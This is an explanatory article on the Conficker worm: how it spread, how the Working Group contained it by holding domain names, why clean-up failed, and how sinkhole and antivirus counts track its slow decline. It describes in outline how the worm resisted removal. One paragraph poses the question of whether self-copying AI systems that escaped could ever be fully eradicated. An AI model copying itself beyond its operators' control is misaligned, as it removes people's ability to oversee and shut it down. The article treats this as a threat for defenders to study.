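# Conficker and whether a self-copying population can be eradicated

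## What is Conficker, and what would it mean to eradicate it?

Conficker, also known as Downadup and Kido, is a computer worm that attacks machines running Microsoft Windows. It appeared in November 2008 and within a few months had infected millions of computers, including some in government offices, universities and military networks. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone having to run it. It needs little more than a network connection and a security flaw in the target computer, whereas most malicious software needs somebody to open a file or install a program.

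Conficker's makers built it to spread and to have every infected machine call out over the internet at regular intervals for new software. Together the infected machines formed a botnet, a set of machines that can take orders from whoever controls the malware. Nobody had publicly identified the makers by the time of the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history of the response compiled for the US Department of Homeland Security from interviews with 15 of the people involved. By then the responders had largely cut the makers off from the infected machines, and the makers later gave up the botnet. The worm kept running, and researchers were still finding it more than a decade after its release, although four weeks before that release Microsoft had offered a free patch for the flaw it exploited.

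### The patch and the first infections

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft (2008) published MS08-067, a patch, or software update, that closes the flaw Conficker later exploited. The flaw lay in the Server service, the part of Windows that lets other computers on a network use a machine's files and printers. A specially crafted request to that service could make the machine run the sender's code, giving the sender complete control. On Windows 2000, Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, the sender did not need an account on the machine, but on the newer Windows Vista and Server 2008, only a logged-in user could reach the faulty code. Microsoft warned that attackers might turn the flaw into a "wormable exploit" and advised customers to install the update immediately. Microsoft's *Critical Product Vulnerability* (2008) describes the update as the first critical one released outside the usual monthly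 cycle since April 2007.

Attackers already knew about the flaw. Microsoft acknowledged "limited, targeted attacks" in the bulletin, and Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran's *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* cites reports that Chinese hackers were selling a ready-made attack for $37.80 in September. According to the Rendon Group, at least two other malicious programs tried to exploit the flaw between the patch's release and Conficker's. Computers that installed security updates automatically were protected from Conficker's first version from the start, but the security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

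The day of the outbreak is unusually well documented. The University of California, San Diego, runs a "network telescope" that monitors a large block of almost unused internet addresses, where most traffic comes from machines probing addresses at random. Aben (2009), in *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope*, counted one to two thousand addresses an hour probing the relevant network port in late October. On 21 November the count reached 114,911 in a single hour. He put the first likely Conficker probe at 01:44 UTC that morning, but the time is less certain than the date because his filter for recognising Conficker also discarded 80% of the probes. Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran, of the research institute SRI International in California, elsewhere give the date as 20 November, possibly because of the time difference, since at 01:44 UTC it was still the evening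 of the 20th there.

### Five versions in five months

Version A spread only through the Server service flaw. An infected machine picked internet addresses at random and tried the attack on each. When it worked, the victim connected back to the attacking machine, downloaded a copy of the worm and loaded it every time Windows started. The worm also searched the local network, so it spread quickly through companies that had many linked machines and were slow to patch them. Porras and colleagues found that a bug in the worm's number generator limited its random search to fewer than a quarter of all internet addresses. The worm still infected machines in some 200 countries by the end of the year.

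Conficker A got its orders through domain generation, a method in which infected machines compute a new list of internet names each day and check them for instructions. Every copy put the current date into the same formula, so all of them produced the same 250 names. The makers needed to register only one of these names and put a program there. The infected machines would run that program only if it carried the makers' digital signature, a cryptographic code that nobody else could produce.

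The Conficker Working Group, an informal alliance of Microsoft, antivirus companies, domain name registries and academic researchers, counted five versions: A, B, B++, C and E. Microsoft labelled the same five A to E, so its C is the Group's B++ and its D is the Group's C. Leder and Werner (2009) recognised only three in *Know Your Enemy*, based on the markers each version sets in memory to check whether another copy is already running. The table uses the Group's names.

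| Version | Microsoft's name | First seen | How it reached machines | What it brought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 21 November 2008 | The Windows flaw | 250 names a day |
| B | B | 29 December 2008 | The flaw, weak passwords on shared folders, USB drives | Shut down antivirus products |
| B++ | C | 16 or 20 February 2009 | As B | Could take updates without contacting a listed name |
| C | D | Late February or 4 March 2009 | As an update to machines already infected | 50,000 names a day, direct exchange of updates between infected machines, much stronger self-protection |
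| E | E | 7 April 2009 | The flaw, and as an update to C | Spam software and fake antivirus software |

Where two dates are given, the Rendon Group's text and table disagree. The earlier date for B++ must be closer to correct, because SRI International's *Conficker Diary* (2009) records a published description of that version on 18 February. *Conficker C Analysis* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) puts the start of C's spread at about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 4 March.

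The same SRI researchers judged that version B mattered most for the size of the outbreak. It tried more than 240 common passwords against shared folders on the local network. It also copied itself to any USB drive plugged into an infected machine, along with a file that made Windows offer the worm under the label "Open folder to view files". Someone who clicked on what looked like the normal option started the worm. Unlike the other two routes, this one needed a person to act, but it carried Conficker to machines that no network probe could have reached. The patch alone was also no longer enough protection, since a fully patched computer with a weak password or an infected drive plugged in could still catch version B.

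Conficker's makers designed the later versions largely in response to the defenders. When the Working Group began blocking the 250 daily domain names, version C raised the number to 50,000, spread over 110 national and other top-level domains (endings such as .uk or .com), and added a way for infected machines to pass signed updates directly to one another. The makers also kept up with cryptography, building MD6, a new algorithm for fingerprinting files, into version B within weeks of its publication. When MD6's inventors corrected a programming error in early 2009, the same correction appeared in version C.

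Variant E finally put the botnet to modest use. It installed Waledac, a program for sending spam, and software that frightened people into paying for fake antivirus protection. The Rendon Group reports a suspicion that Conficker's makers were renting out the infected machines. E was set to delete itself on 3 May 2009, leaving C in place.

### Why removing it was hard

Somebody trying to clean a computer first has to notice that something is wrong. Conficker made this difficult because it used so little processing power and network capacity that the usual signs, a slow machine or a screen full of advertisements, did not appear.

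Suppose the owner does suspect something and thinks of the patch. Installing it closes the flaw but does not remove a program that is already inside. From version B onwards the worm also switched off automatic updates, so a machine infected before it received the patch would not receive later ones by itself. Conficker even made its own temporary repair to the flaw in the machine's memory, which shut out rival malware while leaving an entrance for newer versions of Conficker. (This turned out to help the defenders a little. The altered code responds to network requests in a recognisable way, and Leder and Werner used that to build a scanner that finds infected machines from a distance.)

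The next step would be to download a removal tool, but the worm interfered with the part of Windows that turns website names into network addresses, so the sites of Microsoft and the antivirus companies failed to load while the rest of the web worked normally. A tool brought in another way would not stay open, because version C checked every second for running programs whose names matched a list of 23 security products and repair tools, and closed them. It also disabled Windows Defender and safe mode, the stripped-down startup mode people usually use to remove stubborn malware. It deleted the restore points that would have let the owner return the system to an earlier state, and set the permissions on its own file so that ordinary attempts to delete it failed.

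A specialist could overcome all of this. Leder and Werner published free tools that ended the worm's process in memory and located its file, whose name looked random but followed a fixed rule. Organisations reported that disinfected computers were infected again after a restart, and Leder and Werner wrote another tool to block reinfection. People who saved their documents to a USB drive before cleaning a computer put the worm back when they plugged the drive in again. A company could reinfect its whole network this way, so cleaning only some of an office's machines helped much less than the number cleaned would suggest.

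Sending the infected machines a removal program would have avoided all this labour. The machines contacted listed domain names every day to download a program to run, so a defender who had registered one of those names could in principle have supplied it. But Version B and its successors checked the signature on every download against a 4,096-bit key, and Leder and Werner judged an attack on that scheme infeasible. Registering the names let defenders monitor the infected machines and block their makers from reaching them that way, but not clean them. Someone, usually the owner, had to deal with each computer separately.

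### Four words from disease control

People who fight computer worms speak loosely of stopping, killing or wiping out an infection. Public health officials have had to be more careful, because a disease can return if a government stops vaccinating too early. *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* (Dowdle, 1998) sets out the distinctions that a workshop had agreed on the year before. The distinctions depend on how close to zero the infection has come, over what area, and whether anyone still has to keep working to hold it there.

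In Dowdle's scheme, control reduces a disease to a locally acceptable level and lasts only as long as the effort does. His example is diarrhoeal disease. The closest equivalent for a worm is containment, which means blocking its spread or its controllers' access while infected machines remain. Containing Conficker also depended on continued work, because infected machines computed new domain names every day and somebody had to hold them. The parallel is only loose, because epidemiologists measure control by the number of cases, whereas defenders can contain a botnet without disinfecting any machines.

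Clean-up, also called remediation, means removing the worm from machines already infected. A company that has cleaned its entire network is in roughly the same position as a country that has achieved what Dowdle calls elimination: zero cases within a defined area, with continued measures needed to stop the infection from returning. A group that included Dowdle met in June 1998 and, in CDC's *Post-Conference Small Group Report*, suggested dropping the term "elimination" because many languages do not distinguish it from "eradication", an ambiguity that "clean-up" avoids.

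Eradication is the permanent reduction of an infection to zero worldwide, after which "intervention measures are no longer needed". Dowdle's example is smallpox. For a worm, it means that no running copy is left anywhere and no further countermeasures are needed. The second condition is stricter because a dormant copy can restart the worm. If the last infected computer has been scrapped but an infected USB drive remains in a drawer, no copy is running, but one may start as soon as somebody plugs the drive into an old, unprotected machine. A later definition for diseases, in *Towards the endgame and beyond*, adds that no risk of reintroduction may remain. A worm whose forgotten copies can restart it through ordinary use would fail that test.

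Extinction goes further than eradication. For a disease, it means that the agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory, and Dowdle gives no example of it, though he does for the other terms. Extinction of a worm would mean eradication plus the loss of every stored copy from which the population could be restarted. This is nearly unattainable for Conficker, partly because defenders keep copies. SRI's decoy computers alone recorded more than 13,000 infections by the end of 2008, and the researchers who took the program apart had to keep samples to do it. But a stored sample is dangerous only while there are machines it can infect, and the number of computers with a 2008 flaw declines over time.

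Dowdle also names three signs that a disease can be eradicated: an effective way to interrupt transmission, a practical test for infection, and the absence of any host other than humans in which the agent can survive. Conficker met the equivalent conditions in principle, since there was a patch, there were scanners, and the worm could live only on Windows. In practice, detecting infections was harder. Aben compared the addresses that his telescope caught on 25 January 2009 with the log of a sinkhole, a server run by defenders that receives the calls infected machines make to their controllers. Fewer than half of the addresses on each list appeared on the other. Some of the mismatch came from traffic unrelated to Conficker, but Aben thought that the number of infected machines invisible to both methods could be significant. Dowdle also insists that a tool must work in practice everywhere,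 and a patch can't interrupt transmission if nobody installs it.

In Conficker's history, some of these stages happened without the others. Members of the Working Group told the Rendon Group that their biggest success was keeping the makers from gaining control of the botnet, and that their biggest failure was clean-up. Containment was only partial, because blocking the names took away most of the makers' power to do harm on command but didn't stop versions A and B from searching for new victims and infecting them. According to Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the Group's material, more than seven million systems carried the worm in late October 2009, when the Group still held the names. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports nearly a million still infected six years after the defenders had taken over the names, with the attackers long gone.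 Clean-up without eradication was also common, since an office could disinfect its computers while the worm survived elsewhere. The example of eradication without extinction has to come from medicine, and it is smallpox.

Can anyone eradicate a self-copying population once it has spread across machines with millions of different owners, or is it more realistic to stop its spread and harm and live with the remaining copies? The same question now arises for self-copying AI, meaning an AI system that can install and start a working copy of itself on another machine. If copies of such a system escaped, could people ever be sure they had removed the last one?

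## What did the Conficker Working Group contain, and what did it leave running?

The Conficker Working Group focused on the worm's daily search for domain names, through which its makers could send new software. Whoever controlled those names could cut the makers off from millions of infected machines without touching the machines themselves. How well this worked depended on how the machines generated the names.

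### How infected machines looked for orders

Older botnets usually looked for orders at a few dozen fixed domain names, which security companies had become good at blocking. Conficker used a new list of names each day, so there were no fixed names to block. According to Microsoft's *Conficker Domain Information* (2009), infected machines tried the day's names every three hours. Version A's 250 daily names used five endings (.com, .net, .org, .info and .biz), and version B added .cn, .ws and .cc. Each of these top-level domains is run by an organisation called a registry.

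Every copy of the worm contained the formula that produced the lists, so researchers could extract it and compute the list for any future date. This let them know a name weeks before the makers registered it.

Even so, the defenders had the harder job. They had to hold all 250 names on each list every day, more than 90,000 a year per list, because the makers could use any one the defenders missed.

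Under version C, each machine tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 names. If every machine picked its 500 at random, the makers could reach about 1% of the machines that day with one name, about half with 70 names, and about 95% with 300. Missing a single name therefore did less harm than under version A or B, where it exposed every machine that used the list. But the defenders now had 200 times as many names to hold, and they needed help from registries all over the world because most of the 110 endings belonged to individual countries.

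The owner of a domain name decides which server it leads to, so the group could point its names at sinkholes. These servers recorded each machine's internet address and when it connected, and sent back nothing for it to run. The group had six sinkholes by early February 2009, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009). It then decided to gather the data at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which was neutral ground for members that included commercial rivals. Some worried that a company might use the logs to sell clean-up services, or that criminals might use them as a list of vulnerable machines.

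### How the group came together

The method had already worked briefly against Srizbi, a spam botnet. In November 2008 internet providers cut off McColo, the company hosting Srizbi's control servers, and the infected machines began looking for generated domain names instead. The security firm FireEye registered those names first and kept the botnet's makers out for about two weeks, but it could not afford to continue, and the makers regained control.

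*Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that a small firm called Support Intelligence was registering 500 domain names a day at its own expense to fight Conficker. Piscitello worked on security at ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates domain names worldwide. Support Intelligence asked ICANN for help with the cost on 28 January 2009, the same day that the Shadowserver Foundation, which tracks botnets, set up a mailing list for the people working on the worm. Microsoft had meanwhile approached Rodney Joffe of Neustar, the registry for .biz, and Joffe asked ICANN to waive its registration fees. ICANN had never received such a request before, and it agreed.

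Many of those involved happened to be at a conference in Atlanta on 3 and 4 February. There the registries agreed to block the domain names, which was much cheaper than buying them one at a time. Three companies, Verisign, Afilias and Neustar, managed all five domain endings that version A used. Blocking version B's .cn names required China's cooperation. The group had expected this to be difficult, but the Chinese authorities agreed soon after a public holiday. They ran their own sinkhole, and attempts to share data between China and the United States later caused friction.

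Microsoft announced the partnership on 12 February and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's makers. By then the group already held every domain name the worm would generate over the next ten days. The Rendon Group lists 30 member organisations, including rival antivirus companies such as Symantec, Kaspersky and McAfee, along with Cisco, Facebook and the Chilean registry. The group had no budget, and nobody could give orders. One member called it "a coalition of the willing" whose people would have quit if anyone had tried to force them. Many worked on it at night and at weekends. Governments did little as institutions, although the US government funded SRI's analysis of the worm.

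### Preparing for 1 April

Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) dates the discovery of version C to 4 March. Within days, SRI's researchers published a first analysis showing that infected machines would start using the longer lists on 1 April. Members of the working group later said that an analysis that took six months would have come far too late.

According to the Rendon Group, the defenders had less than three weeks to organise a response in more than 100 countries. ICANN's staff contacted the registries, explained the threat and gave each one a list of domain names to block. ICANN had never tried to coordinate an emergency response with all the national registries, and some of its contact details were wrong. Some operators had to check their national law first. Others refused to block anything without a court order, which was a serious obstacle because the list changed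 every day. One accused ICANN of threatening it. The great majority still cooperated.

The registries also had to avoid shutting down legitimate websites whose names matched generated ones. Such collisions had occurred even with the shorter lists. Southwest Airlines owned a name that millions of infected machines were due to contact on 13 March, and it redirected the name to one of the group's sinkholes after a security company publicised the problem. In a few cases the group shut down legitimate sites by mistake but quickly restored them.

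On 1 April the infected machines began using the new lists, and nothing else happened. The Rendon Group writes that the defenders had blocked all the names. That is hard to reconcile with some registries' refusal to take part, and ICANN's staff had doubted that every registry would act in time. *Conficker Sinkhole*, a later presentation by Zeigast from the Internet Systems Consortium, which helped to run the sinkholes, claims only "some success" for the attempt to contain version C and counts anything short of 100% as failure. The lack of activity that day is weak evidence either way, because the worm's makers do not seem to have tried to send anything.

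### The names the group missed

Conficker's makers had already reached some infected machines in March. Published accounts differ on the dates, partly because the Rendon Group's report contradicts itself. In its main account, a number of machines moved to version C on 5 March, and more moved after the Working Group failed to register domain names due on 10 and 17 March. Its timeline puts the main move on 15 March. The report also gives the number of missed names as two in some places and three in another. Asghari and colleagues mention small errors on "two occasions in March" without giving the dates.

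The move to version C began on 4 or 5 March, depending on the time zone, and continued through the two missed names of 10 and 17 March. SRI International estimates that C began to spread at about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 4 March, which was early on 5 March in UTC. It also reports that a decoy computer infected with version B had received the update by the morning of 6 March, and suspected that the update came through one of the generated names. CAIDA, the internet measurement centre at the University of California, San Diego, found that the number of machines sending version C's traffic peaked on 17 March and then declined slowly. The 15 March date doesn't fit these measurements and is probably a mistake. The count of three would make sense if the first machines had also moved through an unregistered name, but nobody seems to have confirmed that.

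The Rendon Group puts the number of machines that moved from versions A and B to C at nearly a million. This roughly agrees with the sinkholes, which recorded more than a million addresses with version C in April, although one machine can appear under several addresses. Nearly everyone put the whole botnet at more than five million machines, so fewer than one in five moved. One member of the Working Group wrote to the others on 19 March that they had "lost the battle" over the change to C, but most of the machines were still running the older versions.

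Most of the errors were human. Volunteers with full-time jobs generated long lists and had little time to check them. The group later prepared its lists months ahead and checked them again just before each date, which caught several names that a database error had left out.

### Why peer-to-peer updates weakened the blocking

Machines infected with version C could also pass updates directly to one another (peer-to-peer updating). They found each other by searching the internet, without using domain names, so the registries had nothing to block. This made the long lists of domain names more dangerous than they look, because an update that reached 1% of the machines through a single name could then spread to the others.

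Some members of the group came to think that the 50,000 names were a decoy, meant to use up the defenders' time while the makers relied on the peer-to-peer route. This view has some support, since the makers used that route to send out version E about a week after 1 April. Holding the names had not stopped them from giving orders to the machines that had moved to version C.

Versions A and B had no peer-to-peer network, so blocking their 250 domain names a day remained worthwhile. Many members considered those names the more important ones to hold, because losing them would have let the makers move millions more machines to version C. The blocking did not prevent new infections, which Symantec put at 50,000 machines a day in May 2009, including some that owners had already cleaned.

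### The group's own verdict

For its report, dated June 2010 and published in January 2011, the Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the Working Group. All but one considered the effort to prevent a major attack a success, at least with qualifications. They were judging their own work and reviewed a draft of the report, but some evidence supports their view. Conficker's makers released no new version after E and do not appear to have sent any further instructions.

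It is less clear how much of this was the group's doing. The report notes that the makers did not seem to have tried very hard, and suggests that the publicity may have scared them off. Several members thought a determined attacker would eventually have found a domain name the group had missed. The blocking did keep the makers away from most of the botnet, but nobody knows what they would have done with it.

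Members judged clean-up much more harshly, calling it an "absolute failure" and "barely even touched". It had not been a central goal at the start. One member said that in February 2009 the group believed it only had to hold off Conficker's makers until Microsoft and the antivirus companies could get their tools to customers. The group set up a clean-up subgroup only after the rush before 1 April.

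Some doubted that removing every copy was ever realistic. One said that the group should not have taken on the task. The infected machines belonged to other people, and the group had neither the authority nor the money to clean them. One member pointed out that internet providers may pay to clean up their own networks, but there was no way to fund this for the whole internet. In slides from June 2009, Piscitello wrote that the security community could not expect to remove malware from millions of computers, because so many were unpatched and malware writers adapted quickly to each removal method. He also wrote that unlicensed copies of Windows could not receive the patch. This was an overstatement, because Microsoft did offer them security updates, though these did not always work. Joffe, who by then led the group, told The Register (2010) that many companies disappeared from the sinkhole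 logs and returned days or weeks later, probably because they had restored infected backups.

Other members thought a more determined effort could at least have cleaned many more machines. They said the group should have started earlier and contacted internet providers systematically rather than through personal acquaintances. Several people said that only law enforcement could end a threat like Conficker for good. But arresting the worm's makers would have removed only the people who could give it orders, and it would have kept running on every infected machine.

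When interviewed, members of the group most often said they would have told themselves a year earlier to prepare for a longer effort. They never started one project on the worm's code and encryption, which would have taken at least six months, because nobody expected to be needed for that long. Conficker also drew people away from other threats. One member thought that Zeus, another large malware threat, had grown so big partly because "we were all working on Conficker".

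### Who has held the names since

The members were discussing how and when to stop as early as February 2009 but never decided. Nearly all the national registries agreed to keep blocking version C's domain names until the end of that year, but some then said they would not continue. ICANN waived its fees, but the registries still had to pay for staff time. Afilias alone had blocked more than 300,000 names when a spokeswoman spoke to InternetNews for its article *Conficker*, and she expected the total to pass a million within the year. Piscitello concluded that blocking names at the registries does not scale, because attackers can lengthen their lists far more easily than defenders can block the added names.

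The group kept the domain names for versions A and B, and its sinkholes went on running. Asghari and colleagues worked from sinkhole logs that cover February 2009 to September 2014. They thank Chris Lee, Paul Vixie and Eric Ziegast for access, and Lee and Vixie had both been at the Atlanta meeting. The logs have gaps, usually of a few hours and once of several weeks, but as long as the defenders own the domain names, an offline sinkhole only interrupts the count. DomainTools' *Farsight TXT Record*, written nearly seven years after the worm appeared, describes more than 700,000 infected addresses still connecting. It is unclear who holds all the domain names today.

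If nobody held the domains, anyone could register one and receive calls from the infected machines. Joffe warned in 2010 that criminals might do this. A stranger could not send the machines a program without the makers' signature, but could collect the addresses of poorly protected computers to attack in other ways. The makers, or anyone else with their signing key, could take control of the machines again. Some of the Rendon Group's interviewees also feared that a government or a skilled group could take over the botnet without the key, although Leder and Werner had judged an attack on the signature scheme infeasible.

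In 2011 the Conficker Working Group failed to renew three domain names that it used to direct traffic to its sinkholes. Different buyers acquired them and gained access to more than 30,000 names that defenders had taken over. Asghari and colleagues recommend that national clean-up programmes support sinkholes for the long term, and perhaps fund them, because internet providers need the logs to find the customers whose machines are still infected.

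## How many machines stayed infected, and how fast did the number fall?

The sinkhole logs are the longest record of how many machines stayed infected, but they list internet addresses, not machines. Internet providers often give a customer a new address every few weeks or even every day, so one infected computer can appear in the logs under many addresses. All the computers in an office may also share one address, so a hundred infections can look like one. Antivirus companies instead count how many times their software detected the worm, including the times it blocked an infection.

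Nearly every published figure for Conficker uses one of these units, and news reports have often treated them all as numbers of infected computers. Comparing figures from different dates without checking their units can make it seem that the worm collapsed or that it grew.

### Counting addresses

Estimates of the botnet's size varied widely from the start. Those in Senki's archive range from 3 million computers, described as a conservative minimum, to 15 million. In the InternetNews article *Conficker*, Jeffrey Shipley of the network company Cisco said that version C alone had infected about 10 million, including 3 million in China and 200,000 in the United States. He was probably describing all the versions together, because the sinkholes recorded only about one million addresses for version C.

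Sinkhole counts depend heavily on how long the counting lasts. Mikko Hypponen of the security firm F-Secure used the Working Group's data to put the botnet at over 5.5 million active addresses on 24 July 2009, as InternetNews reported in *Researchers*. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Conficker*, Shin, Gu and colleagues (2011) found 24,912,492 addresses in the logs for the first eight days of January 2010 and wrote of "almost 25 million Conficker victims". Many machines had time to change addresses in those eight days, so the higher figure does not mean that the botnet had grown almost fivefold. Asghari and colleagues counted 223 million addresses for the whole of 2009.

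Shin and colleagues knew that changing addresses could inflate their total and that shared addresses could deflate it, but they did not try to correct for either. Asghari and colleagues consider the results skewed by this, because an earlier study of another botnet found that changing addresses could distort infection figures about tenfold in some countries.

The error also varies by country, which makes comparisons hard. A Dutch internet subscriber could keep the same address for months, while a German one usually got a new address every 24 hours. When Asghari and colleagues counted the addresses in the February 2011 logs over periods from three hours to a week, the German total rose much more steeply with the length of the period than the Dutch one. Nearly every infected machine had probably connected by the sixth day, and the number of addresses per day was steady, so they concluded that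 the continued rise came from already infected machines getting new addresses.

Shared addresses, by contrast, make the count too low. Asghari and colleagues left India out of their study because whole internet providers there put their customers behind shared addresses, and they had no clear way to correct for this. DomainTools saw a very large number of calls from a few addresses, which it took to be proxy servers (machines that pass on traffic for a whole network) with many infected computers behind them. An office firewall that blocks outgoing calls hides its infected machines from the sinkholes completely. The Shadowserver Foundation warned that one address in its counts "may not represent a single infection", as quoted in Dark Reading's *Russia, U.S., and Ukraine are home to highest numbers of Conficker-infected IP*.

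### Counting detections

From 2012 onwards, many of the published figures come from antivirus companies. *Examining CONFICKER/DOWNAD's Impact on Legacy Systems*, a 2017 post by the Japanese security firm Trend Micro, reports 2,564,618 detections in 2012, 1,824,000 in 2013, 288,374 in 2014 and 298,000 in 2015. The security news site Dark Reading, in its article *Conficker*, described the same kind of figure as the number of times Trend Micro's software had "detected and blocked" the worm.

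A blocked attempt shows that an infected machine or USB drive is somewhere nearby, but the computer that reports it may never have caught the worm. One infected machine that keeps attacking its protected neighbours can therefore cause many detections. An infected computer with no antivirus software running produces none, and from version B onwards Conficker shut that software down. The totals also depend on who buys the company's products, and eWeek's *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems* points out that security firms' infection figures often disagree for this reason.

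Some news reports misstated Trend Micro's counts. CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* (2017) reported that Conficker had made 2,564,618 "successful infections" that year. That number is Trend Micro's total for 2012, and it counted detections, not successful infections. Dark Reading reported Trend Micro's count of more than 60,000 detections of the Windows flaw in October 2017 as 60,000 vulnerable systems.

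Figures from other companies are no easier to combine. The antivirus firm Bitdefender reported up to 150,000 Conficker detections a month in *After 12 Years, Malware's puzzling Nuisance Worm Conficker Refuses To Die*, several times the "above 20,000" a month that Trend Micro had reported three years earlier. This doesn't mean the worm had come back, because the companies have different customers and Trend Micro's figure may cover only the most common variant. A Bitdefender analyst also mentioned detections on Windows 10, which never had the flaw that Conficker exploits.

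Few worldwide counts were published after 2015, and the best later series covers only Hong Kong. The territory's computer emergency response team, HKCERT, publishes quarterly figures for each botnet. According to its *Hong Kong Security Watch Report*, each figure is the highest number of different addresses that tried to contact the botnet on any one day of the quarter. Using a daily count avoids most of the inflation that comes from counting addresses over long periods.

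| Date | Count | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2009 | Over 5.5 million | Active addresses | *Researchers* |
| Late October 2009 | Over 7 million | "Systems", almost certainly addresses | Senki's archive |
| 1–8 January 2010 | 24.9 million | Addresses over eight days | Shin and colleagues |
| 2012 | 2,564,618 | Detections in the year | Trend Micro |
| 2013 | 1,824,000 | Detections in the year | Trend Micro |
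| 2014 | Nearly 1 million | Machines, a rough estimate | Asghari and colleagues |
| End of 2014 | 12 million | Addresses over six weeks | Asghari and colleagues |
| October 2015 | Over 700,000 | Addresses "routinely observed" | DomainTools |
| 2017, not a full year | About 330,000 | Detections, including blocked attempts | Dark Reading's *Conficker* |
| About 2020 | Up to 150,000 | Detections a month | *After 12 Years* |
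| First quarter of 2019 | 565 | Addresses on the busiest day, Hong Kong only | HKCERT |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 130 | Addresses on the busiest day, Hong Kong only | HKCERT |

The two entries for late 2014 describe the same botnet but differ by a factor of twelve because they use different units.

### How the Delft study measured the decline

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, of Delft University of Technology, wanted to know which countries cleaned up fastest, so they needed a count that treated all countries alike. They counted the different IP addresses in the sinkhole logs each hour. Few machines change their address within an hour, so the daily address changes in Germany hardly affect the result.

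An hourly count is much smaller than the botnet because it misses every infected machine that is switched off or doesn't call during that hour. It can still measure the rate of decline, assuming the visible fraction stays about the same over the years. For example, if the count includes one machine in five and the botnet shrinks from 1,000 machines to 630, the count falls from 200 to 126, and both drop by 37%. The method cannot give a total, because converting addresses to machines would have required many assumptions about how often addresses change. The study's "nearly a million machines" is therefore much less certain than its rates of decline.

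Asghari and colleagues started with the 34 mostly rich member countries of the OECD and added seven other EU members and 23 countries with many Conficker or spam infections. They dropped India and Malaysia, leaving 62 countries. Malaysia's count had jumped up and down for months, probably because of filtering at the national level. They divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers, so that large countries would not look worse just because of their size. To deal with gaps in the logs, they compared each weekly value with the median of the surrounding two months and discarded the 10% of values furthest from it.

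For each country they fitted a curve in two parts:

$$\text{bots}(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}} \;\text{ before the peak}, \qquad \text{bots}(t) = H e^{-\gamma (t - t_P)} \;\text{ from the peak onwards}$$

The first part is logistic growth, in which the number of infections rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off as the worm runs out of vulnerable machines. *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the speed of growth, and *t*₀ is the moment when growth is fastest. The second part starts at the time of the peak, *t*<sub>P</sub>, when the number of infections has reached *H*. From there the number shrinks by a fixed percentage every week, set by the decay rate *γ*.

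The two-part curve describes what happened but doesn't explain it. It accounted for at least 95% of the variation over time in all 62 countries, and the standard epidemic models that Asghari and colleagues had tried fitted worse in almost every one.

The typical country reached its peak in the last weeks of 2010, more than two years after Microsoft released the patch. Peaks ranged from about 0.01% of broadband subscribers to more than 1%. After the peak, the counts followed the exponential curve closely, with no sudden lasting drops that a successful clean-up campaign might cause. The exception was China, where the count fell sharply near the end of 2010. Asghari and colleagues suspected a switch to a newer kind of internet address that the sinkholes could not observe.

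The median decay rate was 0.009 a week, so the typical country lost a little under 1% of its remaining infections each week. Over a year, this leaves e^(−0.009 × 52), or about 63%, of the infections. The number fell by 23% a year in the countries with the slowest decline, where the rate was around 0.005, and by more than 50% a year in those with the fastest. The infected population halves about every 18 months at the median rate and about every two years and eight months at the slow rate.

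These are net rates. A computer that was cleaned and reinfected a week later didn't change the count, so owners must have been cleaning or scrapping machines somewhat faster than the curve suggests. Belarus had a peak well above the median and the highest decay rate of all, so a high peak did not imply a slow decline.

### Running the curve to zero

Asghari and colleagues did not calculate when the last infection would disappear, but the date can be estimated from their curve. A population that starts at *N* machines and decays at a rate of *γ* a week falls to an expected one machine after ln(*N*)/*γ* weeks. For a million machines, ln(*N*) is about 13.8, so the decline takes 1,535 weeks, or about 30 years, at the median rate. At a rate of 0.005 it takes about 2,760 weeks, or 53 years. If the botnet halves every year, as it did in the fastest countries, it takes 20 years.

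The logs end in September 2014. Projected from then, the expected number of infected machines drops below one in about 2034 at the fast rate, 2044 at the median rate and 2067 at the slow rate.

The starting number matters little. If 10 million machines were infected in 2014, the median date would move back by only about five years, while switching from the median to the slow rate moves it by more than 20. The poor quality of the totals is therefore less of a problem for this calculation, since the study measured rates much better than totals.

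When the expected number of infected machines falls to one, there is still a 63% chance that at least one remains, assuming each machine drops out independently. Reaching 95% confidence that none is left would take about six more years at the median rate and eleven at the slow one. The wait could be longer, because machines on the same network can reinfect each other.

A mixture of fast and slow populations causes a more serious problem. If a million infected machines are split evenly between places where the number falls by 50% a year and places where it falls by 23%, the total drops by about 37% in the first year, as in the study's median country. But the fast group soon disappears, and the overall decline slows. After ten years about 37,600 machines remain, nearly all of them in the slow group, compared with about 9,300 if the total had kept falling by 37% a year. The last copy disappears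 only after about 50 years.

The real population is a mixture of this kind, across countries and probably also within them. The slow rate is therefore a better guide than the median to when the worm will disappear, even if the median fits the early years of decline well. The worm could also disappear sooner than either rate implies, for example if the last old computers wear out at about the same time.

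### Did the decline keep to the curve?

The first check appears to support the median rate, but the match could easily be luck. If the botnet had seven million addresses when the typical country peaked, in late 2010, a decline of 37% a year would have left about 730,000 in October 2015. DomainTools reported just over 700,000. But the seven million figure dates from a year before the peak, and DomainTools did not specify the period over which it counted addresses.

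The same DomainTools article contains evidence against a steady decline. Joe St Sauver of Farsight Security, which passed the sinkhole data on to researchers, wrote that the traffic from infected machines to the sinkholes normally ran at around seven megabits a second and had "largely plateaued", falling little if at all in recent times. A 37% drop over a year would have been hard to miss. Traffic is a crude measure, though, because it also depends on how often each machine contacts the sinkholes.

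Trend Micro's detections also levelled off, and more clearly. The company counted 288,374 in 2014, 298,000 in 2015, roughly 300,000 in 2016 and about 330,000 before the end of 2017. At the median rate, the 2014 figure would have dropped to about 71,000 by 2017, and even at the slow rate it would have dropped to about 132,000.

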